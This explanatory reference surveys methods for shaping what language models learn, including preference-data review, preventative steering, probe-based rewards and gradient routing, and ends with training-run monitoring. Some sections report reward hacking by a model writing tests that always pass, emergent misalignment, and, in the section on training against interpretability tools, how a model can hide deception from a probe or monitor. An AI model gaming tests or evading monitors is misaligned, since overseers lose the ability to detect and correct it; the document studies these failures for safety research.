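On 100 test prompts of this kind, the model produced 37 broken links before DPO and 412 after it. A program tested the links, and some websites block automated requests, so both counts may be too high, but this is unlikely to explain an elevenfold increase. *Predictive Data Debugging*, an article by Goodfire, which did the research, concludes that the model learned to appear helpful instead of learning the behavior people wanted.

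The viewer also revealed lessons that few people would think to test for. In one group, the chosen responses praised people who asked about physics, and after DPO the model gave more praise to questions containing nonsense equations. Another group rewarded the model for writing a genre of fan fiction in which a character passes gas in a pond and the fish die.

### Changing the data or the loss

Once a person has rejected a lesson, there are several ways to keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four.

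| Method | What changes during training |
|---|---|
| Filtering | A program removes the pairs, or the words within them, that teach the concept |
| Reward shaping | The loss includes an offset based on how strongly each response shows the concept |
| Activation steering | The program adds the concept to the model's activations, so the model has less need to learn it |
| Inoculation prompting | An added instruction asks for the unwanted behavior during training, and developers leave it out afterward |

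Reward shaping changes the DPO loss to

L = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept's scores in the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the concept is flattery, the chosen response scores 2 points higher and λ is 1. At the start of training, an ordinary pair pulls on the model with a strength of 1 − σ(0), or 0.5. With the offset, this falls to 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, so the pair changes the model only about a quarter as much. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the strength rises to 0.88. Training therefore relies more on pairs in which flattery lost. A negative λ has the opposite effect and strengthens the concept. The scores come from the model's activations, and researchers disagree about whether to use those in training.

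In a controlled test, the researchers rewrote about 5 percent of the training data so that responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions, and all four methods reduced this substantially. But the researchers knew what to look for and used separately written goblin examples to recognize it. The test therefore shows that the methods can reduce a known problem, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would have found the problem.

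Safety was a more realistic case, because some chosen responses in Dolci comply with harmful requests that the rejected responses refuse. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of safety test responses that were harmful, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
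|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Both methods reduced harmful responses to below the pre-DPO level, and the models kept most of the general ability they had gained from DPO. Goodfire calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that one thing gets better without another getting worse. That is fair if the comparison covers only safety and general ability, but with reward shaping, the Llama model failed to answer 15.6 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1.2 percent after ordinary DPO. Filtering reduced harmful responses less but left far fewer harmless requests unanswered, so it may suit a general assistant better. For the two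 smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, so someone who has to choose a setting in advance may get worse results.

A repair can also affect related concepts. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer emojis and tables too. Some of the scores for bold text measured formatting in general. Scores from the sparse autoencoder were more specific, but using them removed less of the targeted formatting.

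Narrow lessons were the hardest to remove. Filtering out 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response reduced broken links from 412 to 354, still far above the original 37. This was the only statistically significant improvement among four narrow behaviors. Removing the group of fan fiction pairs left the fan fiction behavior slightly stronger than ordinary DPO did (3.91 compared with 3.87 on a seven-point scale). Bhalla and colleagues found a larger group of such stories in the data used before DPO, which may explain why removing the later ones did not help. A reviewer who finds a bad lesson should therefore also check earlier training data, and test the model again after any repair.

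### Can people rely on the review?

The concept names could be inaccurate despite the R² of 0.9, because the calculation doesn't use them. If GPT-5-mini called a cluster "polite refusals" when it also contained ordinary apologies, the prediction would be just as good, but a reviewer who relied on the name might make the wrong decision. Bhalla and colleagues checked the names by browsing examples themselves. A stricter test would be to give people only the name and ask them to predict which new responses activate the cluster.

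The amount of material is another problem. Spending one minute on each of the 814 concepts would take more than 13 hours, and combining the concepts with 512 groups gives over 400,000 results. Reviewers therefore depend on the ranking, which favors large differences that appear in both halves of the data, so a rare but dangerous lesson could be far down the list. The viewer also lets people start from a concept or a type of prompt, so they can look up areas where mistakes would be serious, such as medical advice.

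It is also unclear how well the predictions work for other models. The R² figures come from Llama-3.1-8B alone. DPO weakened the safeguards of all four models in the table, including Tulu 3 70B, which was trained on a different preference dataset, but those experiments measured only refusals and did not repeat the full analysis. The internal features are specific to one model, so another model needs its own sparse autoencoder and its own test. The paper also gives two different descriptions of the autoencoder's training data and its position in the model, which makes the work harder to repeat.

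Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building these methods into Silico, its platform for developing models. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created Dolci, has published an account of Goodfire's findings that does not test them independently. According to this account, the work required the individual preference pairs, saved checkpoints, the training recipe and a standard set of tests. Outsiders cannot repeat this kind of study on a model whose developer keeps the preference data private.

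### Describing preferences in words and editing them

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) also describes preference data in words, by finding and labeling features in datasets that people have already judged. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Movva and colleagues use an external embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, while Bhalla and colleagues analyze the model they are about to train. An external model can help describe what people preferred, but it does not show how a particular language model represents the difference between preferred and rejected responses, which may affect what that model learns.

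Wojtowicz and colleagues instead start from possible reasons for a choice. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as humor or emotional depth for films. It then judges which options score higher on each dimension. A program uses these judgments to find a direction in the options' embeddings that matches each dimension.

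Two experiments tested the result. In one, 450 participants judged which of two actions in an everyday moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 participants chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices, and the program estimated how much weight that person gave to each of 10 dimensions.

Some participants could also correct the program. After each choice, it displayed three inferences, such as that the person loves emotionally rich films. One group could accept or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love." The program averaged these answers and added a penalty to the loss that pulled its estimates toward the averages. If it suggested a value of 2 for humor four times, and the person accepted it three times and removed it once, the average would be 1.5 before rescaling.

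The table shows the change in how accurately the program predicted choices it had not used for training, in percentage points.

| Change to the program | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding "accept or remove" corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding five-level corrections | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Because random directions are easy to beat, the researchers also compared the named dimensions with the 10 unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions did about as well on films and slightly better on dilemmas, so using them let people read and correct the model without making it less accurate. Corrections helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from, and helped less as it got more.

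Participants preferred the corrected summary of their tastes in every case, even for films with "accept or remove" corrections, where accuracy did not improve. Someone who asks users only whether a summary looks right could therefore mistake satisfaction for accuracy. The comparison between preference and accuracy is not exact, because participants judged summaries made with fixed settings, while the researchers later tuned the settings to measure accuracy.

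It is uncertain whether this would work for the data that trains language models. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found 15 dimensions for comparing language model responses, including clarity and conciseness. No participants tried correcting these dimensions, which captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with about 15 percent for dilemmas and films.

### Tracing a behavior to the pairs that taught it

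If a trained model already behaves badly, a developer can work backward from the behavior. Goodfire did this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model that refused many harmful requests before DPO. After DPO, it often complied if the request also included an instruction about form, such as a limit of 50 words.

The researchers built a probe, a simple tool for detecting a concept in a model's activations. They took 150 requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered after it. For each request, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and they averaged the results into one direction. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they likewise subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe's direction, which is 1 if the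 two directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Many of the top pairs had a chosen response that complied with an explicit or insulting request and a rejected response that refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO each time:

- Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63 percent, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or unnecessary refusals.
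- Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs reduced them by 78 percent, but mathematics scores fell slightly.
- Removing the data from 4 of the 20 language models that had written the responses reduced them by 84 percent, with no loss in mathematics.

Retraining provides stronger evidence than similarity alone because it shows that changing the selected data changes the behavior. The 120 test requests also came from real conversations with language models. But a language model scored the answers, and no person approved the 30,000 label changes. One of the top five pairs involves a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a model should write it. Swapping the labels on a disputed pair trains the model toward the opposite preference, whereas removing the pair only takes away that example. A developer should therefore have people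 read a sample of the pairs before swapping labels.

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, for which the researchers generated 8,000 requests and 400 responses to each, or 3.2 million responses. The probe also needs examples from a model that has already learned the behavior, so it cannot give a warning before the first training run.

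### Forecasting from data that looks harmless

Reading the data does not always show what a model will learn from it. A model can develop a preference for pandas from examples that never mention them, such as number sequences. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Data2Behavior for the task of predicting such effects before training. The study used ordinary training examples with one answer each, not preference pairs.

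Before training, their method runs the training examples through the model and averages its activations at the last token. It then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?" If the answers shift toward pandas, the method predicts that training will cause the same shift.

The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each target as its favorite.

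| Target | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data detected any of these changes. The new method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, all but New York City, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. These results may overstate how well the method forecasts, because Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. Someone who has not yet trained the model may not know which multiple to choose. Every example in these datasets also carried the bias, while real data would mix such examples with ordinary ones.

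A user also has to know which question to ask, since testing for favorite animals would not reveal a preference for a politician. On Qwen3-14B, the prediction took about 8 minutes on one GPU and the training took 28 to 42 minutes. For a run that short, a developer can train the model and test it. A prediction would save more time on a large run, but the developer would first need a way to choose the multiple without knowing the outcome.

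## Using a model's internals to guide its training

Removing a bad example from the training data also removes anything useful in it. In the February 2026 Goodfire essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes keeping the example and choosing what the model learns from it. He calls this intentional design.

The essay's example is text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. Under the proposal, a person would write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate." Interpretability tools would find the parts of each update that correspond to pirate speech, and the program would apply only the rest.

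### Splitting an update into labeled parts

The split relies on a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Bhalla and colleagues used to find internal features in preference data. Each internal feature has an automatically written label, such as "pirate speech," and a direction in the model's activations. As the model processes a training text, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. It then gives each feature a score:

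score = average over all tokens of [activation × (direction · gradient)]

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds the results. Suppose the activations are only two numbers, and the gradient at one token is (−0.4, −0.3). The arithmetic feature has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 2, so its score is 2 × −0.4, or −0.8. The pirate feature has the direction (0, 1) and an activation of 3, so its score is 3 × −0.3, or −0.9. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative score means that the text pushes the model to strengthen the feature. This token therefore pushes the model slightly more toward pirate speech than toward arithmetic.

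In Goodfire's analysis of the pirate text, the update also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So," which few people would think to look for. But the method, which McGrath himself calls "somewhat hacky," can miss some effects of training. A feature that is inactive in the text always scores 0, even if training on the text would teach the model to start using it. The scores also describe pressure on the activations, while training changes the parameters.

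*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers independent evidence that a model's internal features can show what training teaches it. It tracked the features of one sparse autoencoder through a short training run. The features that grew along with the reward mostly represented paragraph breaks, new lines, headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Further tests indicated that such short runs mainly make answers easier for a grading program to extract. Someone who saw only the rising reward might have concluded that the model was reasoning better.

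### Why deleting the unwanted part fails

According to McGrath, subtracting the pirate direction from the gradient and training on what remains doesn't prevent pirate speech, because the data still reward it and the model learns another way to produce it.

When updates to one part of a model are blocked, training can often reach the same result by changing another part. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x + w₂x, both weights start at 0.5, and the only training example has x = 1 and a target of 3. If a program blocks every update to w₁, training raises w₂ to 2.5 and the prediction still reaches 3. A large network has far more ways to compensate for a blocked update.

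In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on answers that recommend manipulating and hurting people, then used a language model to score how "evil" the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 90.0 after ordinary training and 89.6 when the researchers deleted the part of the gradient that pointed along the "evil" direction in every layer.

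Forcing that part of the gradient to point away from the trait lowered the score to 0.5, so the direction affects what the model learns. But after more than one pass through the data with this change, the model's answers became incoherent.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the same result with a different kind of deletion. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf found a small set of directions linked to this behavior in a 14-billion-parameter model and deleted them from the gradient of the weights. The share of misaligned answers was 26.6 percent with the deletion and 26.7 percent without it.

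McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients). Under this principle, a method should make the unwanted lesson unnecessary instead of blocking it. McGrath asserts that suitable algorithms exist but does not describe one for the pirate text. The essay names several published methods as inspirations, including preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing.

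### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering is the activation steering that Bhalla and colleagues tried on preference data, in which a program supplies an unwanted trait during training so that the model has less need to learn it. The version that researchers have studied most uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the only thing a person has to supply is a description of the trait in words. The rest takes four steps:

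1. The model answers questions under instructions that bring out the trait, and again under instructions that bring out its opposite. A language model checks that the answers fit.
2. A program averages the activations for each group of answers and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, v.
3. During training, the program replaces the activations h with h + εv, where ε sets the strength.
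4. After training, the program stops adding the vector.

The one-parameter model from the start of this reference shows why this can work. With x = 1, a target of 3 and w = 1, the model predicts 1, and training would normally raise w. Suppose a program adds 2 to every prediction during training. The prediction is now 3, the loss is 0 and w stays at 1. Once the program stops adding 2, the model predicts 1 again, so it has learned nothing from the example.

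If the program adds 3 instead, the prediction is 4 and the gradient is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers w to 0.8, and further training moves w toward 0. Adding too much of the trait therefore trains the model to have less of it.

Grant and colleagues measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without the vector, the gradient pushed the activations toward the "evil" direction, and with ε set to 2 it pushed them away. The trait score after training was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a steering strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. A random vector the same size as the one used at a strength of 2 left 98 percent of the trait in place, so the effect depends on what the vector represents.

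Steering against one trait can also keep the model from learning other things in the same text. In another test, Grant and colleagues wrote the "evil" answers in capital letters to see whether the model could still learn a harmless habit from them. After ordinary training, 99.4 percent of the model's writing was in capitals. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8 percent, and stronger steering blocked the habit. Someone who steered against pirate speech should therefore also check how much arithmetic the model had learned.

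A more practical test had better results. Training a model on new facts can make it more likely to state things it is unsure of, which increases hallucination (false statements presented as fact). In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training, each phrased in 20 ways. They compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector whenever the finished model answers, applying each strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level.

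| Version of the model | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | About 6% |
| Ordinary training | 93% |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering kept most of the new knowledge and hardly affected performance on a test of general knowledge. It also did no measurable harm when Chen and Arditi applied it to data that did not teach the unwanted traits.

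Grant and colleagues reduced hallucination much less, from 99.3 to 86.0 on the same model and from 99.2 to 98.5 on a smaller one. They trained on answers that contained hallucinations and steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi trained on true facts and steered every layer. Either difference could explain the gap.

Steering can also change other behavior unintentionally. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured how often three models complied with harmful requests. Steering against hallucination lowered the compliance rate from 61.0 to 22.0 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.2 to 6.3 percent on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Much of this drop may have come from undoing the effect of training on the hallucination data, which had made the models far more compliant.

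Steering against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, had mixed effects. On the larger Qwen model, results on one safety test did not change overall, but the rate of unsafe answers on another rose from 42 to 59 percent. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of these tests, so a team that checked only those scores would have missed the other changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

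### Rewarding a model with a probe

A program can read the activations instead of changing them, and use the result as a reward. The February essay announced a study of this approach, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published the same month. The goal was to reduce hallucinations in long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

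Checking such an answer properly takes a strong language model with web search, which is expensive to run on every answer during training. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a limited set of answers, and trained probes to predict its judgments from Gemma's activations. Training then went as follows:

1. One probe finds each factual claim in the model's answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
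2. If a claim looks false, a separate prompt asks the model to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and a third or fourth probe scores its activations. Withdrawals and corrections have separate probes because a good correction must also supply a true replacement.
4. The frozen copy also judges whether the response is readable and relevant. The reward is the product of these two judgments and the probe's score.
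5. Reinforcement learning updates the model but not the copy or the probes.

For example, a response that scores 1 for readability, 0.9 for relevance and 0.7 on the probe gets a reward of 0.63. Because the scores are multiplied, a low score on any of them makes the reward low.

The published 58 percent reduction in hallucinations comes from the whole system, including continued monitoring after training and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

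| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| The model writes more carefully after corrections appear in its answer | 35 |
| The corrections fix or withdraw false claims | 13 |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get only the 10 percent reduction. The original model, with the same monitoring and corrections, had a reduction of about 31 percent, which means much of the benefit did not require training. The probes caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, and 42 percent of those still had no adequate fix.

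The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. The main advantage of the probes was their lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. But Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and the final evaluation, so any consistent errors it makes could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked its judgments by hand to reduce this risk.

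### Removing a concept or confining it

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept's directions from the activations throughout training. Unlike deleting the concept from the gradient, this forces the model to answer without using the concept, so strengthening the concept doesn't lower the loss. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on two models in the original study, but a person had to interpret a new set of internal features for each model.

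In Nadaf's experiment, removing the same directions from the activations instead of the gradient lowered misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf notes that this change is hard to interpret because the same alignment score measured both the unwanted behavior and the trained task.

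*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer test, in which every dataset taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one case, the training data gave harmful recommendations about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn only to answer in French. Across nine such tests, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among existing methods, and concept ablation did worse on average, but the results varied too much between tests to settle the ranking. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that concept ablation only modestly reduced the biases that narrow training leaves in a model's activations.

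Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behavior but controls where it is stored. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method, which uses a mask for each training example to determine which parameters that example can update. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used an improved version to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and kept more of the other knowledge than filtering out biology articles did.

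In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to cheating. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing both a solution and a test for it, and it earned a reward if the solution passed, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passes. The researchers added two sets of parameters to the model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, they updated only the set they planned to delete.

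By the end of training, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts with both sets in place. After the researchers deleted one set, it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. A version without routing still cheated about 22 percent of the time after the same deletion, so the larger reduction depended on directing the updates. Preventative steering also reduced cheating on this task but did not eliminate it.

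### Where a person decides

None of these methods can determine by itself which lessons are unwanted. The table shows where that decision enters.

| Method | What a person decides | What programs do |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting updates | Which labeled features the model should not learn | Label the features and compute their scores |
| Preventative steering | Which trait to prevent and how strongly to steer | Produce the example answers and the vector |
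| Probe rewards | What counts as a false claim and a good correction | Label examples and score responses |
| Concept ablation | Which internal features represent the unwanted concept | Remove those features during training |
| Gradient routing | What the monitor should flag | Flag attempts and direct the updates |

In the experiments, people mostly made one decision before training about a whole trait or kind of behavior. The pirate proposal would allow a separate decision for every example, but no person could make millions of them. Goodfire suggests instead giving a language model a constitution, a set of principles written by people, and having it decide which labeled parts of each update to keep.

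Misleading labels are already a risk for people who review preference data. They would then matter even more, so people would still have to check a sample of the model's decisions against the training texts. This arrangement is hypothetical, and the essay reports no test of it.

### Does training on a tool spoil it as a check?

Many AI safety researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training so they can use the tools to inspect the finished model. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes two well-known versions of this objection in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such tools "the most forbidden technique," because it teaches a model to defeat the tools people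 need to notice when it misbehaves.

Suppose a model represents an intention to deceive with two numbers. A probe reads only the first, while the rest of the model uses their sum. The numbers are (3, 0) when the model gives a deceptive answer, and training penalizes the probe's reading. The penalty disappears if the model becomes honest, but it also disappears if the numbers change to (0, 3), because the probe then reads 0. The sum is still 3, so the model deceives as before. Ward and colleagues found that models trained with penalties from an imperfect monitor can learn to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect.

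The severity of the problem may depend on how training uses the tool. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by one of the researchers behind concept ablation, distinguishes including a probe's score in the loss from using it in reinforcement learning. In the first case, the gradient shows exactly how to change the activations to lower the score, while reinforcement learning doesn't provide that information. The essay also considers it riskier to retrain the probe regularly than to freeze it, because training would then work against every new probe and might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, researchers may still be able to train a new one afterward. The essay presents these views as intuitions that need testing.

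Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model adds another safeguard, because the trained model cannot alter the copy's activations and can raise its reward only by writing different text. It might still learn to write text that misleads the probe. But Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the original's. They tested this on a single training run and acknowledge that more training could change the result.

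Hallucination may also be easier to address than deception. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that training tends to produce whatever is easiest to learn, so a tool works if evading it is harder to learn than the wanted behavior. A model can easily earn a high reward by withdrawing a doubtful date. But if deception helps it succeed at its main task, it may lose more reward by becoming honest, and evading the probe may be easier.

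Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training would use fast tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Testing could use slower ones, such as language models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate the model at length. But both sets of tools may fail together if they depend on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. McGrath acknowledges this limit and calls all such solutions hypothetical.

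Critics who replied to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also argue that when a model behaves well after training on its behavior, researchers can still inspect its internals to find out why. If training used the internals too, researchers may have nothing deeper to inspect. The essay's author replies that internals provide several sources of evidence, so one kind of tool may still work when another fails. The author also doubts that interpretability is a dependable check yet, and does not trust any current lie detector for language models. These doubts weaken the case for always keeping today's tools out of training, but they are also a reason to be cautious about using those tools as rewards.

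Byrnes accepts the objection for language models and defends only a design modeled on the brain. He argues that human compassion works like a reward from an interpretability tool, because merely believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger it. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, unlike a language model. The reward changes what a person wants, but it does not directly change the beliefs that triggered it, so it creates no direct pressure to hide them.

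Even in the brain-like design, if the system happens to try a deception that the tool misses, the reward will encourage it to do the same again. Byrnes thinks the design is worth studying but does not claim it would work. One reader suggested using gradient routing to apply these rewards only to parameters that hold desires, though nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters or could acquire them without becoming less capable.

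The experiments cannot settle the dispute for the most capable models. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and most had between 4 and 14 billion. Nearly all the runs were short compared with a leading model's full training. In Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath and his co-founder Dan Balsam agreed that the methods are immature and probably should not be used on frontier models today.

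A team that wants to try this kind of training on a smaller model can reduce the risk by choosing a separate test before training and never using its results as a reward. The team should also confirm that the test detects known cases of the unwanted behavior, both in the original model and in a version deliberately trained to show it. Otherwise, if the test finds nothing after training, the team can't tell whether the behavior is gone or the test never worked.

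## Watching a training run and changing it by hand

A training run can go wrong even when the data and the loss are what people want. Updates can become too large, a computer can break down, or the model can stop improving. The engineers who run the job, called operators, watch a few measurements and step in when they see a problem. They mostly change run settings, such as the learning rate or the checkpoint to resume from.

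### What the measurements can show

The training loss is available at every step, but it is noisy because each batch contains different examples. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, gives the average loss over the last 100 steps (1.78) as its result, because the lowest loss from a single step would make the model look better than it is.

The loss also depends on the data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Almost halfway through that model's main training, the team switched to a different mix of text, and the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10. The two losses were measured on different text, so the rise does not show that the model got worse.

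The validation loss avoids this problem because operators measure it on a fixed set of examples that the model never trains on. It also reveals overfitting. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is memorizing its training examples. But the validation loss usually does not reveal shortcuts such as the hospital tags, because the validation examples tend to contain them too.

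Operators also watch the gradient norm, which measures the size of the whole gradient. If a model has two parameters with gradients of 3 and 4, the norm is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Many runs clip the gradient, which means shrinking it whenever the norm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the two gradients become 0.6 and 0.8.

The K2 Team tested whether a rising norm predicted jumps in the loss of its largest model and found a clear link only in the last ten steps before a jump. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm during those steps nearly doubled the odds of a jump, while the norm 11 to 100 steps before the jump did not measurably improve the prediction. The team suspects that the late rise is already part of the jump, so the norm probably would not give operators time to react.

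The size of the updates has to be measured separately from the size of the gradients, because most large runs do not just multiply the gradient by the learning rate. Adam, a common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), divides an average of recent gradients by their typical size over a longer period. If a parameter's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time and then jumps to 0.1, the average of recent gradients adapts within about ten steps under common settings, but the estimate of typical size takes about a thousand. The first update after the jump is therefore 1.8 times as large as usual, and the tenth is almost five times as large. *COPUS* (2026) attributes the loss jumps that follow an increase in batch size to this kind of lag. A checkpoint has to include these running averages, called the optimizer state, or training will not resume as it left off.

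None of these numbers measures what the model can do, so operators also run saved checkpoints on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Test scores can change when the loss does not. During one stage of training the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion parameters, a knowledge score fell by about 28 points and a mathematics score by about 15, with no jump in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

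A score can also change because of the test itself. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, attributes unstable mathematics scores partly to a change in answer format that the grading program could not read. Some other scores rose sharply at the start of a training stage and then stayed flat. The team thinks the model had changed its style rather than learned anything new.

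Reading some of the model's answers is the quickest way to tell these cases apart. Twenty answers may be enough to see that the model now writes "seven" where the grader requires "7," or that it repeats itself endlessly, as small K2-Horizon models tended to do after long training. But a sample of 20 has about an 82 percent chance of missing a failure that affects one answer in a hundred.

The table lists common symptoms. Most have several possible causes, so operators should do the check before they act.

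| Symptom | Likely causes | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss jumps and returns within a few steps | An unusual batch, or a few oversized updates | Validation loss before and after | Continue |
| Loss jumps and stays high | Learning rate too high, unstable optimizer state, hardware fault | Replay from a checkpoint | Return to an earlier checkpoint, and lower the learning rate if the jump recurs |
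| Loss changes level when the data change | Easier or harder text | Validation loss on the same examples | Usually none |
| Training loss falls while validation loss rises | Overfitting | Repeated examples in the data | Add data, or stop and use an earlier checkpoint |
| Loss hardly moves | Learning rate too low or too high, or gradients near zero in part of the model | Size of gradients and updates, short trials at other rates | Change the rate or repair the affected part |
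| Test score drops while the loss is steady | New answer format, or a lost ability | Sample outputs, and the next checkpoint's score | Fix the grader, or change the data |
| Loss is no longer a valid number | Numerical overflow or damaged parameters | First step with an invalid value | Load the last sound checkpoint |

The K2-V2 run shows why it helps to watch more than the loss. The team had considered lowering the learning rate to zero, but below 0.0000015 the overall size of the parameters stopped changing, possibly because the updates were too small for the computer's numerical precision. The team took this as a sign that the model might have stopped learning, so they ended the main stage of training at a higher rate.

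### Working through a loss spike

A loss spike is a sharp jump in the training loss. Suppose an operator saves a checkpoint every 250 steps and the loss has been around 0.90, but at step 10,120 it reaches 1.60. The K2 Team uses this formula to decide whether a jump is larger than ordinary noise:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and its recent median. The constant makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations. If the MAD is 0.008, z is 0.70/0.0119, or 59. The team counts any z above 5 as a spike, so this qualifies.

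The height of a spike is not enough to decide whether to intervene. In the largest K2-Horizon model, one spike with a z-score of about 15 lasted a single step and did no visible harm. During another spike, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team rolled training back about 2,100 steps, and the spike did not return.

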